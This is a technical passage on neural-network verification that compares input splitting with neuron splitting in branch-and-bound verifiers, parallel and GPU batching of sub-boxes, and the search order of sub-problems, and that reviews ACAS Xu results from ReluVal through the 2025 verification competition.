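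1. Choose an unstable neuron. Here there is only one, and its weighted sum $z=x+y$ ranges over $[-2,2]$.
2. Make two copies of the problem. Add the constraint $z\ge0$ to one copy and $z\le0$ to the other. Every input satisfies at least one of the constraints, so the copies together cover the whole box.
3. Replace the ReLU by $z$ in the active copy and by 0 in the inactive one. The outputs become $(x+y)/2$ and $-(x+y)/2$.
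4. Compute the output's range in each copy, subject to its constraint. The minimum is 0 in both, which proves the property.
5. If a copy were still undecided, choose another unstable neuron in it and repeat.

The constraint is essential in step 4. Without it, the active copy would minimize $(x+y)/2$ over the whole box and get $-1$ again.

Splitting the input takes much longer here because the neuron changes phase along the diagonal $x+y=0$, so it stays unstable in every sub-box that the diagonal crosses. If ReluVal halves $x$ and $y$ in turn, it needs 38 sub-boxes to prove the bound of $-0.1$, while splitting the neuron takes two cases.

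A linear-program solver can apply the constraint directly. Backward substitution needs another way, because it ends by setting each input to one end of its range and so can't take account of a constraint that links several inputs. β-CROWN, which gives α,β-CROWN the second half of its name, moves the constraint into the formula. Wherever $z\ge0$, subtracting a positive multiple of $z$ can only lower the output, so for every $\beta\ge0$

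$$\min_{\text{box},\;z\ge0} f \;\ge\; \min_{\text{box}}\,(f-\beta z).$$

In the active copy, $f-\beta z = (\tfrac12-\beta)(x+y)$, whose minimum over the box is $-2\,|\tfrac12-\beta|$. This is $-1$ for $\beta=0$ and 0 for $\beta=\tfrac12$. Every positive $\beta$ is sound, so the verifier can search for the best one by gradient steps, as it does for the slopes.

### Two search trees

If $k$ neurons are unstable, splitting neurons produces at most $2^k$ final cases, however many inputs the network has, whereas the worst-case number of sub-boxes from splitting inputs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Each final case is a linear program, so a search that splits neurons always ends, even if the network's worst output is exactly at the limit.

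Suppose a verifier has time for a tree 20 levels deep, or about a million final pieces. With five inputs, it can halve each input's range four times, making it 16 times narrower. For an image network with 784 inputs, it can split at most 20 of them on any path through the tree, so at least 764 keep their full range. If that network has only 30 or 40 unstable neurons, splitting 20 of them could remove a large part of the uncertainty.

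Input cuts also have advantages. Bunel and colleagues point out that both halves of a split box contain inputs, whereas neuron splits can combine phases that no input produces together. For example, no $x$ makes $\max(0,\,x-0.5)$ active and $\max(0,x)$ inactive, but a verifier that splits both neurons must still rule out that combination. An input cut also tends to narrow the ranges in every layer, while fixing a neuron's phase may not narrow those in earlier layers unless the verifier propagates the new constraint backwards.

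A rough calculation shows where the balance lies. Suppose that $n$ unstable neurons contribute equally to the error in the output range, and that each neuron's range depends equally on all $d$ inputs. Splitting one neuron removes its whole contribution, or $1/n$ of the error. Halving one input shortens every neuron's range by a fraction $1/(2d)$, and the error of a ReLU relaxation is proportional to the width of the range if zero keeps its relative position. The input cut therefore removes about $1/(2d)$ of the error, which is more than the neuron split removes if

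$$n > 2d.$$

By this estimate, splitting inputs is better when more than 10 neurons are unstable for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, and when more than 1,568 are unstable for a network with 784 input pixels. In real networks, a few neurons often cause much of the error, which favours splitting them, and splitting either inputs or neurons can also make other neurons stable. The estimate covers only one splitting step, but it explains why the number of inputs matters so much.

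### The early comparisons

Wang and colleagues relied entirely on input bisection in ReluVal. They built Neurify later in 2018 because bisection became much less efficient as the number of inputs grew. Neurify finds the unstable neurons, starts with the one for which the output's gradient is largest, splits it into active and inactive cases, and passes both to a linear-program solver. If neither case allows a violation, the property holds. Otherwise the solver returns a candidate input, and Neurify runs the network on it. If the output doesn't violate the property, Neurify splits another neuron.

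On average, Neurify was 20 times faster than ReluVal and 5,000 times faster than Reluplex, though its tighter linear relaxation accounts for part of this. According to Wu and colleagues, Neurify still split the inputs of ACAS Xu networks. For changes in an image's brightness or contrast, it halved all the pixel ranges together. A single number describes a uniform change in brightness, even though hundreds of pixels change, so splitting that number's range is as simple as splitting one input.

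In 2020, Bunel and colleagues published the first broad comparison of the two kinds of split. On ACAS Xu, they compared two versions of their own verifier, both of which used linear programs to compute ranges. One version halved the longest side of the input box, and the other split the first unstable neuron. The two performed almost equally well.

Choosing carefully which input to split made a much larger difference. BaBSB, the paper's best method on ACAS Xu, tries halving each input's range, estimates the output's lower limit on both halves, and splits the input for which the lower of the two estimates is highest. It settled 98.40% of the 188 properties within an hour, while Reluplex, which splits neurons, settled 79.26% in two hours. With 784 inputs, however, BaBSB would have to estimate limits for 1,568 halves before every split.

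Bunel and colleagues tested networks that classified handwritten digits and had up to 4,804 neurons. They first tried the properties that a mixed-integer solver, which gives each neuron a 0-or-1 variable for its phase, could settle within 100 seconds. With the same time limit, Reluplex, Neurify, Ehlers's verifier Planet and the simple neuron-splitting version settled none of them, while BaBSB, which splits inputs, settled some. So splitting neurons doesn't help if the verifier chooses them badly or spends too long on each case.

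The method that succeeded was BaBSR, which also splits neurons but scores them first. Leaving out a term for the neuron's constant, the score is

$$s = \nu\,\frac{-lu}{u-l},$$

where $\nu$ is the weight with which the neuron's upper line enters the output's lower limit, or 0 if the upper line doesn't enter it. The fraction is the greatest gap between the upper line and the ReLU, so the score estimates how much the limit would improve if the verifier removed that gap. A single backward pass gives the scores of all the neurons.

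BaBSR also calculates neuron ranges with a fast formula instead of linear programs, so it examines more cases, but the ranges are looser. It had the best overall results on the image networks, although the mixed-integer solver did slightly better on the hardest properties of the smaller network. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's scores become unreliable after many splits.

Splitting neurons can work better than splitting inputs even when a network has few inputs. Bunel and colleagues tested this on TwinStream, a set of 81 artificial problems on networks with 5, 10 or 25 inputs. The neurons in each layer of these networks are highly correlated, so fixing the phase of one neuron can also settle several others that compute nearly the same thing. The two input-splitting methods did worst on these problems, and Bunel and colleagues recommend neuron splits for such networks. But the correlation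 also made BaBSR's scores misleading, because they are calculated as if the other neurons stay as they are.

In 2020, Wu and colleagues compared both kinds of split within the Marabou verifier. The table gives the number of problems solved, with a limit of one hour per problem. The taxiing networks estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image.

| Problem set | Inputs | Problems | No partition, 1 core | Input partition, 8 cores | Neuron partition, 8 cores |
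|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 180 | 141 | 175 | 170 |
| Taxiing | 128 or 2,048 | 200 | 175 | 144 | 181 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 300 | 151 | 97 | 203 |

On ACAS Xu, splitting neurons rather than inputs made little difference. On images, splitting inputs was worse than not splitting at all, even with eight times as many processor cores. Wu and colleagues observed that many splits leave one or both sub-problems about as hard as the original.

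Marabou chooses which neuron to split by polarity, defined as $(l+u)/(u-l)$ for a neuron with range $[l,u]$. A neuron with range $[-1,9]$ has a polarity of 0.8. Splitting it gives an inactive case with range $[-1,0]$, which is probably easy, and an active case with range $[0,9]$, which is nearly as hard as the original problem. Marabou therefore picks the neuron with polarity closest to 0 among the first 5% of unstable neurons, counted from the input side, because earlier neurons affect more of the network.

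Lopsided neurons can still be useful before the search starts. Wu and colleagues fix each unstable neuron in its smaller phase and run Marabou on the problem for two seconds. If this rules out a violation in that phase, Marabou can keep the neuron in its other phase for the rest of the search. With this preparation, Marabou proved 463 true properties instead of 458, but it found counterexamples to 99 false ones instead of 101.

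Two verifiers that split inputs can differ greatly in speed. On ACAS Xu, Neurify proved 133 true properties in an average of 11 seconds each, while Marabou with input partitioning proved 130 in an average of 377 seconds. Wu and colleagues attribute Neurify's speed to how rapidly it splits the input region. Marabou splits a sub-problem only after failing to solve it within a time limit.

### What current tools do

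The solvers in these comparisons are now out of date. Bunel and colleagues identified linear programs as the main bottleneck for large networks and suggested using graphics processors to compute tighter neuron ranges more efficiently. *Fast and Complete* (2020) applied this approach to neuron splits by running fast range calculations on many cases in parallel. α,β-CROWN now handles neuron splits with backward substitution and the multiplier $\beta$, so it doesn't need to solve a linear program for each case.

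Verifiers have chosen between input and neuron splits according to the problem since at least 2020, when Wu and colleagues split inputs for ACAS Xu and neurons for images. α,β-CROWN splits inputs on ACAS Xu, on the stability problems for neural controllers and on the nn4sys networks, the three problem sets on which *Clip-and-Verify* tested the shrinking of sub-boxes. Marabou 2.0, released in 2024, by default splits the inputs only if there are ten or fewer.

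Such a rule takes no time to apply, but the number of inputs can be misleading. It would choose input cuts for TwinStream networks with five or ten inputs, where neuron splits worked better. It would also choose neuron splits for a brightness property, although all the pixels depend on one number. In that case, the user can add a first layer that computes the pixels from the brightness, so that the network has a single input.

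A verifier can also learn which neuron to split. Bunel and colleagues mention a method by Lu and Kumar (2020) that trains a graph neural network, which works on data arranged as linked nodes, to imitate strong branching. Strong branching tries many possible splits and keeps the best, which usually gives a small search tree but is slow at every step. The trained network makes a similar choice much faster, but training it takes a lot of computation before verification starts.

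### Smooth neurons and feedback loops

Neuron splits are less effective if the activation function is smooth. A ReLU is linear in each of its phases, so one split removes its error completely. Halving the range of a function such as $\tanh$ gives pieces that are closer to linear but still curved, so the verifier may have to split the same neuron repeatedly, and the limit of $2^k$ cases no longer applies.

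Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, prove that the relaxation error of their smooth neurons is at most proportional to the square of the width of the range. Halving the range therefore divides the error by about four. In the rough calculation above, splitting one smooth neuron removes only $3/(4n)$ of the total error instead of $1/n$. Halving an input removes about $1/d$ instead of $1/(2d)$, because the squared width shrinks about twice as fast as the width itself. Cutting an input is now better if

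$$n > \tfrac34 d,$$

compared with $n>2d$ for ReLUs. With 17 inputs, for example, input cuts would win with 13 or more smooth neurons, but only with 35 or more unstable ReLUs.

Splitting inputs suits feedback loops for a different reason. A neural controller reads the state of a robot or aircraft, chooses an action, and then reads the resulting state. To verify 20 steps, the verifier chains 20 copies of the controller, with a model of the system's motion between them. The chain has 20 times as many neurons, but its only inputs are the numbers that describe the starting state. Splitting the set of starting states can narrow the neuron ranges at every later step, whereas splitting a neuron in the last step does little to narrow the ranges in the first 19.

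### Choosing between both at every step

Albool and Shoukry built BernBRS, a method that compares input cuts with neuron splits each time it has to divide a region. It works on networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials, smooth curves with an easily computed range on any interval. BernBRS solves a slightly different problem from the verifiers above. It looks for all the inputs in a box that lead to a stated set of outputs, and returns an inner set of inputs that all lead to those outputs and an outer set that contains every such input. If the inner set fills the box, the network satisfies the property everywhere in it.

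BernBRS encloses each neuron between two parallel lines. The resulting upper and lower formulas for the output are then parallel too, and the distance between them is exactly

$$\sum_j |\Lambda_j|\,w_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the vertical distance between neuron $j$'s lines and $\Lambda_j$ is the weight with which that neuron enters the output. Each term, $\theta_j=|\Lambda_j|\,w_j$, is therefore one neuron's share of the error. BernBRS uses these shares to choose a split:

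1. Give each neuron a score of $\tfrac34\theta_j$, the approximate reduction from halving its range.
2. For each input $i$, estimate the fraction $S_{ji}$ of neuron $j$'s range that is due to that input. Halving the input shrinks the range by a factor of about $1-S_{ji}/2$, so the input's score is

$$\sum_j \theta_j\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{S_{ji}}{2}\right)^2\right).$$

3. If the best input has a higher score than the best neuron, halve that input. Otherwise split one or more neurons.

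Each fraction $S_{ji}$ is large when there are few inputs and shrinks as their number grows, so splitting an input tends to work better with few inputs and splitting a neuron with many. The rule doesn't need a threshold for the number of inputs.

When BernBRS chooses to split neurons rather than inputs, it often splits several at once, because halving one neuron's range can achieve very little in a network with many inputs. A neuron reaches either end of its range only if all the inputs move its value in the same direction, which almost never happens for randomly chosen inputs. For a typical first-layer neuron with 1,024 inputs, the value falls within a central interval covering 9% of the range for all but about 0.006% of the input volume. BernBRS estimates this interval as the mean plus or minus four standard deviations of the neuron's values on random inputs.

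Dividing every neuron's range into a lower tail, a centre and an upper tail would give $3^p$ combinations for $p$ neurons. BernBRS instead nests the divisions. It splits off the two tails of the first neuron, keeps that neuron in its centre, and then splits off the two tails of the second. After $p$ neurons there are two tails for each, plus one piece in which all the neurons lie in their central intervals. This gives at most

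$$2p+1$$

pieces, or 21 for ten neurons instead of 59,049. Together they cover the original region, so an unlucky random sample can make the search slower but can't make the result unsound.

BernBRS processes the pieces with the largest estimated volume first, so it usually leaves the tails until late. This suits a search for most of the inputs that lead to a given output, but an exhaustive proof must also decide every tail, however small its volume.

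Albool and Shoukry compared BernBRS, which splits neurons, with a method that uses CROWN's relaxation and only cuts inputs. Both had about the same time on image classifiers with 784 or 3,072 inputs. The input-cutting method made a median of 4,095 cuts, but in all 108 runs it failed to prove that any part of the box led to the required output. BernBRS made about 400 splits, and its inner set covered an average of 2% to 85% of the true set, depending on the network. Some of this advantage may come from other parts of BernBRS, such as a backward pass that shrinks the ranges before each split. The comparison included no other neuron-splitting method because the available ones were designed for ReLU networks.

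The same rule gave almost the opposite result for a feedback loop. Albool and Shoukry trained a controller for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables, and chained up to 20 steps of it with a linear approximation of the robot's motion. The longest chain has 2,560 neurons with curved activation functions but only 17 inputs. Over 200 runs, 99.6% of BernBRS's splits were on inputs.

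## How much does analysing sub-boxes in parallel gain?

Even with well-chosen splits, a verifier may have to examine millions of sub-boxes on a hard problem. It can divide them among many processors because calculating the neuron ranges for a sub-box requires only the network's weights and that sub-box's limits. The processors communicate only to hand over new sub-boxes or to report a counterexample, which ends the search.

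When the property is true, $p$ processors can finish the same calculations at most $p$ times faster than one. The gain is usually smaller, mainly because some parts of the input box need to be split far more than others, and it isn't known in advance which parts these are.

### Uneven trees and idle processors

Wu and colleagues give an example with two processors. One split produces parts that take 10 and 300 seconds, and another produces parts that take 150 and 160 seconds. Both add up to 310 seconds of work, but the proof takes 300 seconds with the uneven split and 160 with the even one.

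Bisection can be even more uneven. ReluVal needs eight sub-boxes to prove that $g(x)=\max(0,x)-x/2$ stays above −0.01 on $[-1,2]$. After each cut, it proves the bound immediately on the half without the kink but, except after the last cut, has to cut the other half again. It examines 15 boxes on eight levels. Two processors would finish in eight steps instead of 15, but a thousand would be no faster, because the verifier can't examine a half before cutting the box it comes from.

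Suppose a proof examines $n$ boxes on $h$ levels and each box takes one step. In any step, either all $p$ processors are busy, which can happen at most $n/p$ times, or the processors clear every box on the list. Clearing the list removes one level from what remains of the tree, so it can happen at most $h$ times. The total is therefore at most

$$\frac{n}{p} + h$$

steps. An evenly grown tree that ends in 65,536 sub-boxes has 131,071 boxes on 17 levels. Eight processors would finish it almost exactly eight times faster than one. Ten thousand would be only about 5,000 times faster, because none of the first 14 levels has enough boxes to occupy them all.

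When Wang and colleagues ran ReluVal in parallel, a few slow threads often kept refining their sub-boxes while most of the other processors were idle. Starting a new thread for every sub-box would spread the work better, but scheduling the threads takes time. A symbolic-interval calculation on an ACAS Xu network takes about 156,000 multiplications, or 0.16 milliseconds at a billion per second. If starting a thread took 0.05 milliseconds, it would add about a third to that time.

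ReluVal instead looks for the parts of the tree likely to be deepest and redistributes them among the other threads. Wang and colleagues describe this rebalancing only briefly and leave it out of the table that measures ReluVal's other optimisations. They report that ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, which doesn't run in parallel. Some of that advantage must come from the extra processors, which number 8 in the paper's abstract but 16 in its description of the set-up.

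### Splitting again after a time limit

Split-and-Conquer, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues describe for Marabou, balances the work without predicting which parts are hard:

1. Cut the problem into $N_0$ parts and put them in a queue, each with a time limit $T_0$.
2. Let each free processor take a part from the queue and run the solver on it.
3. If the solver finds a violation, stop the whole search.
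4. If it proves the part, discard the part.
5. If it runs out of time, cut the part into $N$ smaller ones and put them in the queue with a time limit $F$ times as long.
6. When the queue is empty and every processor has finished, the property is proved.

The parts can come from input cuts or neuron splits. In most of their experiments, Wu and colleagues set $N_0$ to the number of processors, so that every processor could start at once, and used $N=4$ and $F=1.5$. The first time limit was one second for every ten ReLUs, or 30 seconds for an ACAS Xu network, which has 300. After 12 timeouts in a row, that limit grows to more than an hour. This growth helps to guarantee that the search ends, because the limit eventually exceeds the time the solver needs for any part.

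A call that times out is mostly wasted work, since the solver starts afresh on the smaller parts. Wu and colleagues prove that on a true property, fewer than $1/N$ of the calls time out. Suppose $t$ calls do, with $t$ at least 1. The search begins with $N_0$ calls and each timeout adds $N$ more, so there are $N_0+Nt$ calls in total, and

$$\frac{t}{N_0+Nt} < \frac{t}{Nt} = \frac1N.$$

They state the result for $N \le N_0$ because their proof also counts the original problem as a call that timed out. The algorithm never runs the solver on the original problem, so the count above doesn't require that condition. The count does require the property to be true, since a violation ends the search while parts are still in the queue.

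With $N=4$, fewer than a quarter of the calls time out, but those calls can still take up most of the processor time. If eight calls time out after 30 seconds each and the resulting 32 parts take one second each, the timed-out calls make up 20% of the calls and use 88% of the processor time. If the 32 parts take 40 seconds each, the timed-out calls use 16% of the processor time.

In the earlier comparison of input and neuron splits, Marabou with input splits solved more ACAS Xu problems on eight cores than on one, but fewer digit-classifier problems. On ACAS Xu, eight cores found 45 violations in a total of 4,884 seconds, while one core found 40 in 17,224 seconds. On the digit classifiers, each timeout probably created more work for the cores without much progress.

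Splitting the input region very quickly can cause trouble later in the search. Wu and colleagues observed that Neurify, which splits this way and also runs in parallel, solved some problems very fast but solved very few after 1,500 seconds. They suggest that by then it had created too many sub-regions.

To test Split-and-Conquer with many more processors, Wu and colleagues ran it on AWS Lambda, a cloud service that can start many small programs at once. They chose five of the hardest true ACAS Xu properties that Marabou could prove in under two hours on four cores, and used between 4 and 1,000 workers. Subproblems had an initial time limit of 5 seconds, and those that timed out were split into more parts when there were more workers, from 4 parts with four workers to 16 with a thousand. The running time fell at a steady rate up to a little over a hundred workers. With more workers the gain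 shrank, but by then the proofs took only a few minutes.

The time limits themselves may explain part of this. A part that results from eight timeouts in a row can't start until

$$5\,(1+1.5+1.5^2+\dots+1.5^7) \approx 246$$

seconds have passed, which is about four minutes, however many workers are free.

### Parallel reachable sets

A verifier can also compute in parallel a network's exact reachable set, which is the set of all outputs the network can produce from the input box. *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Tran, Musau and colleagues, 2019) represents this set as a collection of polyhedra, which are regions with flat sides. At each unstable neuron, the paper's tool, NNV, cuts a polyhedron in two. It leaves the part where the neuron is active unchanged and sets the neuron's output to zero in the other part. At each layer, NNV processes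 the incoming polyhedra in parallel.

NNV also has two approximate methods. One encloses each layer's values in a single box. The other, the mixed method, starts with exact polyhedra, merges them into a fixed number of boxes when there are too many, and continues with the boxes. Tran and colleagues tested all three methods on digit classifiers, with seven pixels allowed to vary.

| Network | Method | 1 core | 2 cores | 4 cores | Speed-up with 4 cores |
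|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 141 neurons | Exact | 243.6 s | 153.3 s | 142.1 s | 1.7 |
| 141 neurons | Mixed | 163.0 s | 118.7 s | 114.3 s | 1.4 |
| 141 neurons | Single box | 0.005 s | 0.72 s | 0.78 s | 0.007 |
| 250 neurons | Exact | 684.6 s | 328.5 s | 222.8 s | 3.1 |
| 250 neurons | Mixed | 72.7 s | 51.2 s | 45.1 s | 1.6 |
| 250 neurons | Single box | 0.006 s | 0.65 s | 0.80 s | 0.008 |

Tran and colleagues write that computation time falls linearly with the number of processors, but these figures don't support that. The single-box method became over a hundred times slower in parallel because starting MATLAB's pool of workers took much longer than the calculation. The method also had little to gain from parallel workers, since it analyses only one box per layer.

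The exact method also begins with a single polyhedron, so only one core has work in the first layer. Every core must finish a layer before any can begin the next. If part of the calculation always ran on one core and the rest divided perfectly, the two-core time for the smaller network would imply that the one-core part takes about 63 seconds and the whole calculation takes 108 seconds on four cores. The measured four-core time was 142 seconds, so uneven polyhedra or communication probably slowed it further.

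### Batches on a graphics processor

A graphics processor contains thousands of simple arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on different numbers. Range calculations suit it well. To apply interval arithmetic to $B$ sub-boxes at once, the verifier writes their lower limits as the columns of a matrix $L$ and their upper limits as the columns of $U$. The limits of the next layer's weighted sums are then

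$$L' = W^+L + W^-U + b, \qquad U' = W^+U + W^-L + b,$$

where $W^+$ contains the positive weights, $W^-$ the negative ones, and the constants $b$ are added to every column. Replacing negative entries by 0 applies the ReLU. The formulas are the same for one sub-box as for ten thousand, and the processor can reuse each weight for the whole batch once it has loaded it.

Backward substitution works in much the same way, with linear coefficients instead of the limits. Every sub-box goes through the same sequence of operations. A neuron may be unstable in one sub-box and stable in another, but this changes only the numbers the verifier multiplies by.

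Linear programming is poorly suited to graphics processors. Each step of a simplex solver depends on the result of the one before, and the number of steps varies between sub-boxes, so a large batch would take as long as its slowest sub-box. Li and colleagues likewise say that methods based on logic solvers and mixed-integer programs scale poorly because they can make little use of graphics processors.

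*Fast and Complete*, which introduced the batched approach that α,β-CROWN builds on, reports speed-ups of up to five times over the best verifiers of the time. The speed-up is far smaller than the number of sub-problems in a batch, probably in part because the method's bounds are looser than those from linear programs, so it needs more splits.

The input-splitting version of α,β-CROWN first searches for a violation by taking gradient steps from many starting points at once, then computes bounds over the whole input box. If neither step settles whether the property holds, it runs the usual branch-and-bound loop, but takes up to $B$ sub-boxes from the list at a time (where $B$ can be in the tens of thousands) and bounds them in one batch.

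At about 200 forward passes per sub-box, as counted earlier, analysing ten thousand ACAS Xu sub-boxes requires roughly 26 billion multiplications. At ten trillion multiplications per second, this would take about 3 milliseconds.

Actual rates are lower and vary widely. With relaxed clipping after each cut, the figures in *Clip-and-Verify* imply about 17,000 sub-problems per second on ACAS Xu and 680,000 on the stability problems. The ACAS Xu total covers many short runs, so start-up time may account for some of the difference.

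Batching also removes the problem of slow threads, because every sub-box in a batch takes the same time. A region that needs many cuts adds more sub-boxes to later batches. The processor has spare capacity only when the list holds fewer than $B$ sub-boxes, as it does at the start, near the end, and throughout a long thin tree like the one for $g$.

Memory limits the batch size. When backward substitution bounds a whole layer of 50 neurons in an ACAS Xu network, it needs up to 50 coefficients for each of 50 lower and 50 upper formulas. At four bytes per number, this is 20 kilobytes per sub-box, or 200 megabytes for ten thousand sub-boxes. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs and layers of 512 neurons, the coefficients take about 3.2 megabytes per sub-box, so a batch of the same size would need 32 gigabytes.

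### What more processors can't buy

Analysing 10,000 sub-boxes at once gains about 13 levels of bisection, since $2^{13}=8{,}192$. That is enough to halve every side of a box with five inputs about 2.7 times, but with 784 inputs it is only enough to halve fewer than 2% of the sides once.

The table shows the average factor by which each side could shrink if the verifier spread the cuts evenly over the inputs. With $p$ sub-boxes and $d$ inputs, this factor is $p^{1/d}$.

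| Sub-boxes at once | Levels of bisection | 1 input | 5 inputs | 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 1.5 | 1.003 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 4.0 | 1.009 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 10,000 | 6.3 | 1.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 1,000,000 | 16 | 1.018 |

When the error is proportional to the side lengths, the same factors apply to the smallest margin the verifier can prove in a given time. With five inputs, proving a margin half as large takes up to 32 times as many processors. With 784 inputs, no realistic number of processors can replace tighter ranges or neuron splits.

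Adaptive cutting can need only a few extra sub-boxes when the margin shrinks. But if those sub-boxes surround a single worst point, they tend to lie on successive levels of the tree, so the verifier has to create them one after another. Extra processors help most when the output stays close to its limit over a large region, because the tree is then wide at every level, though it may also be too big to finish.

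### Which sub-box to examine first

The order in which the verifier examines the sub-boxes matters if the property is false, because it can stop as soon as it finds a violation. If the property is true, it has to prove the property on every sub-box. It then produces the same tree of sub-boxes in any order, because whether it splits a sub-box depends only on the range it computes there.

The order in which the verifier analyses boxes still affects memory. In the even tree that ends in 65,536 sub-boxes, if the verifier takes one box at a time and always chooses the newest, its list never holds more than 17 boxes. If it finishes each level before starting the next, the list grows to 65,536.

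Searching in parallel reduces the time lost to an unlucky search order. Suppose the first half of a problem takes 100 seconds to prove and the second half contains a violation that takes one second to find. One processor working in that order takes 101 seconds, while two processors working in parallel take one second, a speed-up of 101. A similar effect may have occurred on the taxiing networks, where Marabou found 34 violations in 4,591 seconds on one core and the same number in 433 seconds with neuron splits on eight cores, a speed-up of 10.6. However, splitting the problem also changes how the solver searches.

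Wu and colleagues also changed which case Marabou examines first when it splits a neuron. It starts with the active case if most of the neuron's range is above zero, and with the inactive case otherwise. They reasoned that the wider range is more likely to contain a violation. Over all their problems, this change raised the number of violations found from 101 to 105 and the number of proofs from 458 to 461. The increase in proofs is probably because the same rule guides how Marabou repairs violated ReLU relations.

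Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, developed Oliva, which ranks sub-problems by how likely they are to contain a violation. Oliva splits neurons, but the same idea applies to sub-boxes. The ranking combines two quantities:

- **The computed bound.** The further it is beyond the property's limit, the more likely a violation.
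- **The number of splits so far.** Ranges contain less error after more splits, so a bad bound is more likely to reflect a real violation.

In the paper's small example, the original problem has a bound of −2.1. A negative bound means the property is still undecided. The problem's two halves have bounds of −2 and −1.8. Oliva splits the half with −2 first and finds a violation after examining five problems, whereas searching level by level takes seven.

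Oliva has a greedy version, which always takes the highest-ranked sub-problem, and a random version, which sometimes picks lower-ranked ones, especially early on, in case the ranking is misleading. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 690 image-classification problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The greedy version solved 539 and the random version 510. A baseline that used the same bounds and the same rule for choosing neurons, but took sub-problems in order of arrival, solved 276.

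The greedy version's median speed-up over the baseline was 2.2 times, and individual results ranged from 81 times faster to 50 times slower. The gains came mainly on false properties. On true ones, Oliva and the baseline took about the same time, so most of the additional problems Oliva solved were presumably violations that the baseline hadn't reached within the limit.

Oliva also solved more problems than α,β-CROWN, which solved 307. However, Zhang and colleagues ran every tool on an eight-core machine and don't mention a graphics processor, so α,β-CROWN probably ran without the large batches it relies on for speed.

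## Which networks have been verified over their whole input domain?

Proofs that cover a network's whole input domain exist mainly for networks with very few inputs. Examples are safety certificates for simple controllers with two to six state variables. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, but each property proved for them covers a tiny part of the input domain, and the one property that covers almost all of it is false. For image classifiers, proofs cover only small neighbourhoods of chosen images.

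### ReluVal's results on ACAS Xu

In 2018, Wang and colleagues ran ReluVal on the ten ACAS Xu properties from the Reluplex work and on five of their own. The table shows seven of the fifteen, with times totaled over all the networks tested.

| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | over 443,561 s | 14,603 s | over 30 |
| 2 | 34 | 123,420 s | 117,243 s | 1 |
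| 3 | 42 | 35,040 s | 19,019 s | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 220,331 s | 47 s | 4,729 |
| 7 | 1 | over 86,400 s | 9,240 s | over 9 |
| 9 | 1 | 116,442 s | 15,640 s | 7 |
| 12 | 1 | 2,556 s | 0.104 s | 24,580 |

Wang and colleagues report an average speed-up of 200 times, but it's unclear how they calculated this. If we count each unfinished Reluplex run as taking its full time limit, the fifteen speed-ups have a mean of about 2,300 and a median of 107. Property 12 alone accounts for 70% of the mean. ReluVal's total running time over all fifteen properties was only 8.5 times shorter than Reluplex's, because ReluVal spent two thirds of its time on property 2, where it had almost no advantage.

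ReluVal also ran in parallel, which Reluplex doesn't, so most of the saving in total time could have come from the extra cores. The paper gives figures of both eight and sixteen cores. If ReluVal kept eight busy, it used about as much processor time as Reluplex over the whole set; if it kept sixteen busy, it used almost twice as much. This comparison probably overstates ReluVal's relative processor time somewhat, because some Reluplex runs never finished and would have taken longer.

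The paper's abstract mentions a property that ReluVal verified within four hours, while Reluplex ran for more than five days without a result. These figures fit property 1 and are totals for 45 networks, so ReluVal averaged about five and a half minutes per network.

The results also give times but no verdicts, so speed-ups on proofs can't be separated from speed-ups on counterexamples. ReluVal's 0.104 seconds on property 12 could mean that the property was very easy to prove, or that one of the first points it tried violated it.

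Property 2 shows how much the search for violations matters. Later results show that most of the networks violate it, yet ReluVal took an average of 3,448 seconds per network. By default, ReluVal checked for violations only at the midpoint of each sub-box.

A gradient search can find violations much faster, but it isn't reliable if it starts from only a few points. Wang and colleagues tried the Carlini-Wagner attack, a standard gradient-based search, on 40 ACAS Xu problems with known violations. It found 6 from ten random starting points and 24 from fifty, while ReluVal found all 40.

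### The same networks in 2025

Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems in the 2025 verification competition, within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The three tools proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. PyRAT solved 185 problems and CORA solved 183.

α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA ran on a cloud machine with 32 virtual processor cores and a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. The machine for nnenum and PyRAT had 64 virtual cores and no graphics processor, so special hardware isn't essential for these networks.

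On property 1, α,β-CROWN typically took about 8 seconds per network, including about 6 seconds to start up. Excluding start-up, it took about 2 seconds, compared with ReluVal's average of 325 seconds on different hardware. nnenum starts in under a second and finished most of these proofs in 1 to 3.5 seconds in total, but at least two took about a minute.

On most of the networks that violate property 2, α,β-CROWN reported a violation after about 6.4 seconds, so the search itself took less than half a second. The progress since ReluVal is most striking here, and it comes from a better search for violations, not from tighter ranges.

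Kaulen and colleagues list the results by number without naming the properties, but the order can be inferred because two groups of three violations fall exactly on the networks that Katz and colleagues left out of properties 3 and 4. If this order is right, property 7 is false, so the network sometimes advises a strong turn when the loss of vertical separation is far off. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 6.4 seconds including start-up, and NeuralSAT took 94.6 seconds.

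The other properties cover much less. The next table gives each input box's volume as a share of property 7's box, calculated from the limits that Wang and colleagues list.

| Property | Share of the input domain | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5,000 | true on all 45 networks |
| 3 | 1 in 40 million | true on 42 networks, false on 3 |
| 5 | 1 in 180 million | true on the one network tested |
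| 6 | 1 in 2,000 | true on the one network tested |
| 7 | practically all | false on the one network tested |
| 8 | 1 in 900 | false on the one network tested |
| 9 | 1 in 3.5 million | true on the one network tested |
| 10 | 1 in 29,000 | true on the one network tested |

Property 4 fixes the intruder's heading at a single value, so its box has no volume. No property in the list has been proved on more than about 0.05% of the domain, although some parts of the domain matter more than others, since an intruder a few hundred feet away matters more than one ten miles away. "Verified on ACAS Xu" therefore means that a tool has settled a standard list of problems, most of them about particular kinds of encounter.

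Newer figures may exist, because VNN-COMP, the organisation behind the competition, scheduled the next edition for 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon.

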